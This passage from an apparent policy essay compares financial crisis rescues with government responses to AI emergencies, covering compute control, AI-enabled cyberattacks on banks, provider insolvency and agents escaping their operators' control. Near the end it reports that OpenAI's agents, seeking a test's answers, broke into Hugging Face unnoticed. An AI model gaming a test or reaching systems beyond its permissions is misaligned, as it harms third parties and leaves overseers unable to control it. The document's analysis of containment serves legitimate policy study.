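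Control over compute is strongest where a system needs a great deal of it, as in training a new model. Running a copy takes far less. Full control would demand something like the plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which governments would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip introduced in 2022. Two standard servers hold that many. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could be split into 6,250 groups of 16, and somebody might move any of them to an ordinary building. The plan involves gathering chips into monitored facilities in advance, which no government could do during an emergency.

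Engineers could build some controls into the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges this feasible in principle, though some techniques are much less mature than others. It also warns that governments can impose such controls only while chip-making remains concentrated, so the opportunity may pass. A government can also cut off computers more easily when they are on its own territory.

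Mengesha and colleagues compared what governments would need in a global catastrophe with what they would need if humanity's survival were at stake. In their small pilot, the survival scenarios added only one kind of action, containment, aimed at compute, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. A government preparing for the worst outcomes therefore has a short list to work on, even if none of the items is as dependable as an emergency loan in a financial crisis.

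### AI emergencies that are partly financial

Money still helps when an AI emergency reaches the financial system. Danielsson stresses that the damage from a cyberattack depends on when it happens. Banks can usually contain an attack that comes on a calm day. During a panic like that of March 2020, officials and banks' crisis teams are already busy, and lenders may mistake a payment missed because of a computer failure for a sign that the bank is insolvent.

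An attacker can wait for such a moment, because signs of stress such as higher borrowing costs are public, or create one by spreading a false report that a bank is failing. As early as 1814, a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with false news of Napoleon's death, and share prices in London rose before the hoax was exposed. A convincing fake video could now reach depositors everywhere within seconds.

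The New York Fed's overnight loan to the Bank of New York in 1985 shows that lending can help a solvent bank with broken computers. But the Fed could still deliver the money that night. Danielsson points out that if an attack disables the payment system, the central bank may be unable to get cash to the banks that need it.

Suppose an attack stops the bank with 100 depositors in the earlier example from paying anyone for three days. If the government guarantees every deposit, the 90 people who can wait have no reason to run when payments resume. The ten who need cash immediately still go without, and so do the workers if one of the ten has wages to pay. Central banks can deal with the panic using their existing tools, but getting cash to those ten requires a working payment system or a backup.

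Financial authorities took the danger seriously in 2026. In July, the European Central Bank asked the heads of about 110 banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with AI-driven cyber threats (Colliander, 2026, *Nya hotet mot bankerna stavas AI och inte kredit*). The Bank for International Settlements explained in a bulletin that banks and payment systems depend on long chains of software and suppliers, so a problem can spread far beyond one firm. The IMF warned in a note that attack and defence at machine speed could move too fast for people to respond.

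On 31 August Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, which set up the board after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that cross borders. Bailey called the cyber risk from advanced AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system and asked firms to prepare for disruption at several of them at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). His letter also warned that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly fall (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). Danielsson worries that these two events could happen at the same time.

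The warnings continued into the winter. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* reports that a European Central Bank publication of 16 November noted banks' unequal access to the advanced models they could use for defence. On 3 December Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported calls for the authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and act on big technology companies' poor patching. Most of this activity is warnings and requests for plans. It may improve banks' defences, but it does not give a central bank a second way to deliver money if the first fails.

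#### When an AI provider runs out of money

If an AI provider's only problem is a lack of money, a government can also pay to keep its service running. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* describes a precedent. In October 2022 a court ordered the liquidation of UKCloud, which provided computing to British public bodies. The government did not save the company, but it supplied £20 million to keep the services running while customers moved elsewhere. All of them had moved by February 2023, reportedly without unexpected disruption to public services.

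Private lenders can sometimes do the same. When the American data centre company Cyxtera entered bankruptcy in 2023, some of its existing lenders committed up to $200 million, and the company reported no interruption to its service. But moving an AI service may be harder than moving data. According to Internet Policy Review, a customer may need licences, encryption keys, staff and replacement capacity as well as the data, and a different model may not do the same job even with the same data.

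### Which parts of a rescue carry over

Another reply to the sceptics is that AI emergency plans can borrow procedures from financial crisis response even if they have no equivalent of money. A government can test a shutdown beforehand, just as Silicon Valley Bank could have tested moving its collateral. This reply is correct but incomplete, because good procedure in finance led to a remedy that worked, and preparation achieves little if decision-makers have no effective action to choose.

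The table rates eight elements of a financial rescue against the four types of AI emergency. Each rating describes whether the element could work if a government prepared it, not whether any government has. All the ratings are inferences from the financial cases and the AI incidents of 2026, not findings from the sources.

| Element | AI-driven cyberattack on essential services | Agents outside their operators' control | Stolen or published weights | Loss of an AI service |
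|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early recognition | Partly: victims see the damage but may not know the cause | Partly: the owner's monitoring can catch it, if it is running | Partly: publication is obvious, but theft may not be | Carries over: customers notice at once |
| Prior authority | Carries over: a law can let officials direct companies and disconnect systems | Carries over: a law can allow a shutdown order | Partly: a law can cover developers and cloud companies but not every holder | Carries over: a law can allow loans and rationing |
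| Overwhelming promise | Partly: it can calm depositors but not stop the attack | No: officials rarely know what the agents want | No: a copy works whatever anyone promises | Partly: it needs spare capacity behind it |
| Exposure data | Partly: officials can map shared software but not unknown flaws | Partly: the owner knows where it started the agents, not where they went | No: nobody can list every copy | Carries over: registers can show who depends on whom |
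| Pause | Partly: it works if the attacker uses a company's service | Partly: it works if the owner can reach every machine | No: nobody can switch off every copy | No: the pause is the emergency |
| Small group of deciders | Carries over: a few officials can coordinate the defence | Partly: they depend on the developer's engineers | Partly: many others have to act on their decisions | Carries over: a few officials can decide who gets capacity first |
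| Contractors | Carries over: security firms already help victims | Partly: few outsiders know the system | Partly: they can protect targets but not recover copies | Partly: rivals can help only if they have capacity |
| International coordination | Partly: a government may be behind the attack | Carries over: the owner and other countries usually want the agents stopped | Partly: one country can publish what others restrict | Partly: governments may keep capacity for themselves |

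Promises and pauses did most to stop the financial panics, but neither carries over fully to any of the four types of AI emergency. Authority granted in advance carries over best, but it is largely missing. Bailey warned that G20 countries lack systems for managing the deployment of advanced models, according to The Express Tribune's *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026). Of the four types, the loss of a service is most like a financial crisis, and stolen or published weights are least like one.

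Some ratings are debatable. The rating for international coordination against escaped agents would drop to "partly" if the agents belonged to a government that denied losing control of them. Counting the ratings would also be misleading, because lacking a remedy matters more than lacking a contractor.

#### The overwhelming promise in each emergency

A government under cyberattack can guarantee deposits, and so keep an attack on one bank from causing runs on others, but it cannot guarantee that a hospital's computers will work tomorrow. It can promise to retaliate only if it knows who the attacker is. In another of RAND's exercises, participants playing senior US officials faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Shenk and colleagues found that working out who or what was responsible was a key need, because it would shape how other countries responded.

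A promise to escaped agents would have to address whatever they are pursuing. OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test, so a message that the test had been cancelled might have removed their reason to break into Hugging Face. But nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening, and hundreds of agents would all have had to treat the message as true. A responder could try a message like this alongside a shutdown but could not rely on it.

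If a government bought back stolen weights, the purchase would not reliably contain them, because a thief, unlike a borrower repaying a loan, can keep a copy of what they hand over and sell it again. The offer would also encourage other thieves. A reward for information about the theft makes more sense, because it could lead investigators to the thief before copies spread.

If a service stops because the provider has run out of money, a government can promise to pay its bills, and people have good reason to believe it. If the service stops because of a technical fault or a shutdown order, the government has to promise replacement capacity, which it may not have. Officials would need to know the cause before they spoke, because customers would soon find out that a promise of money did not relieve a shortage of computing power.
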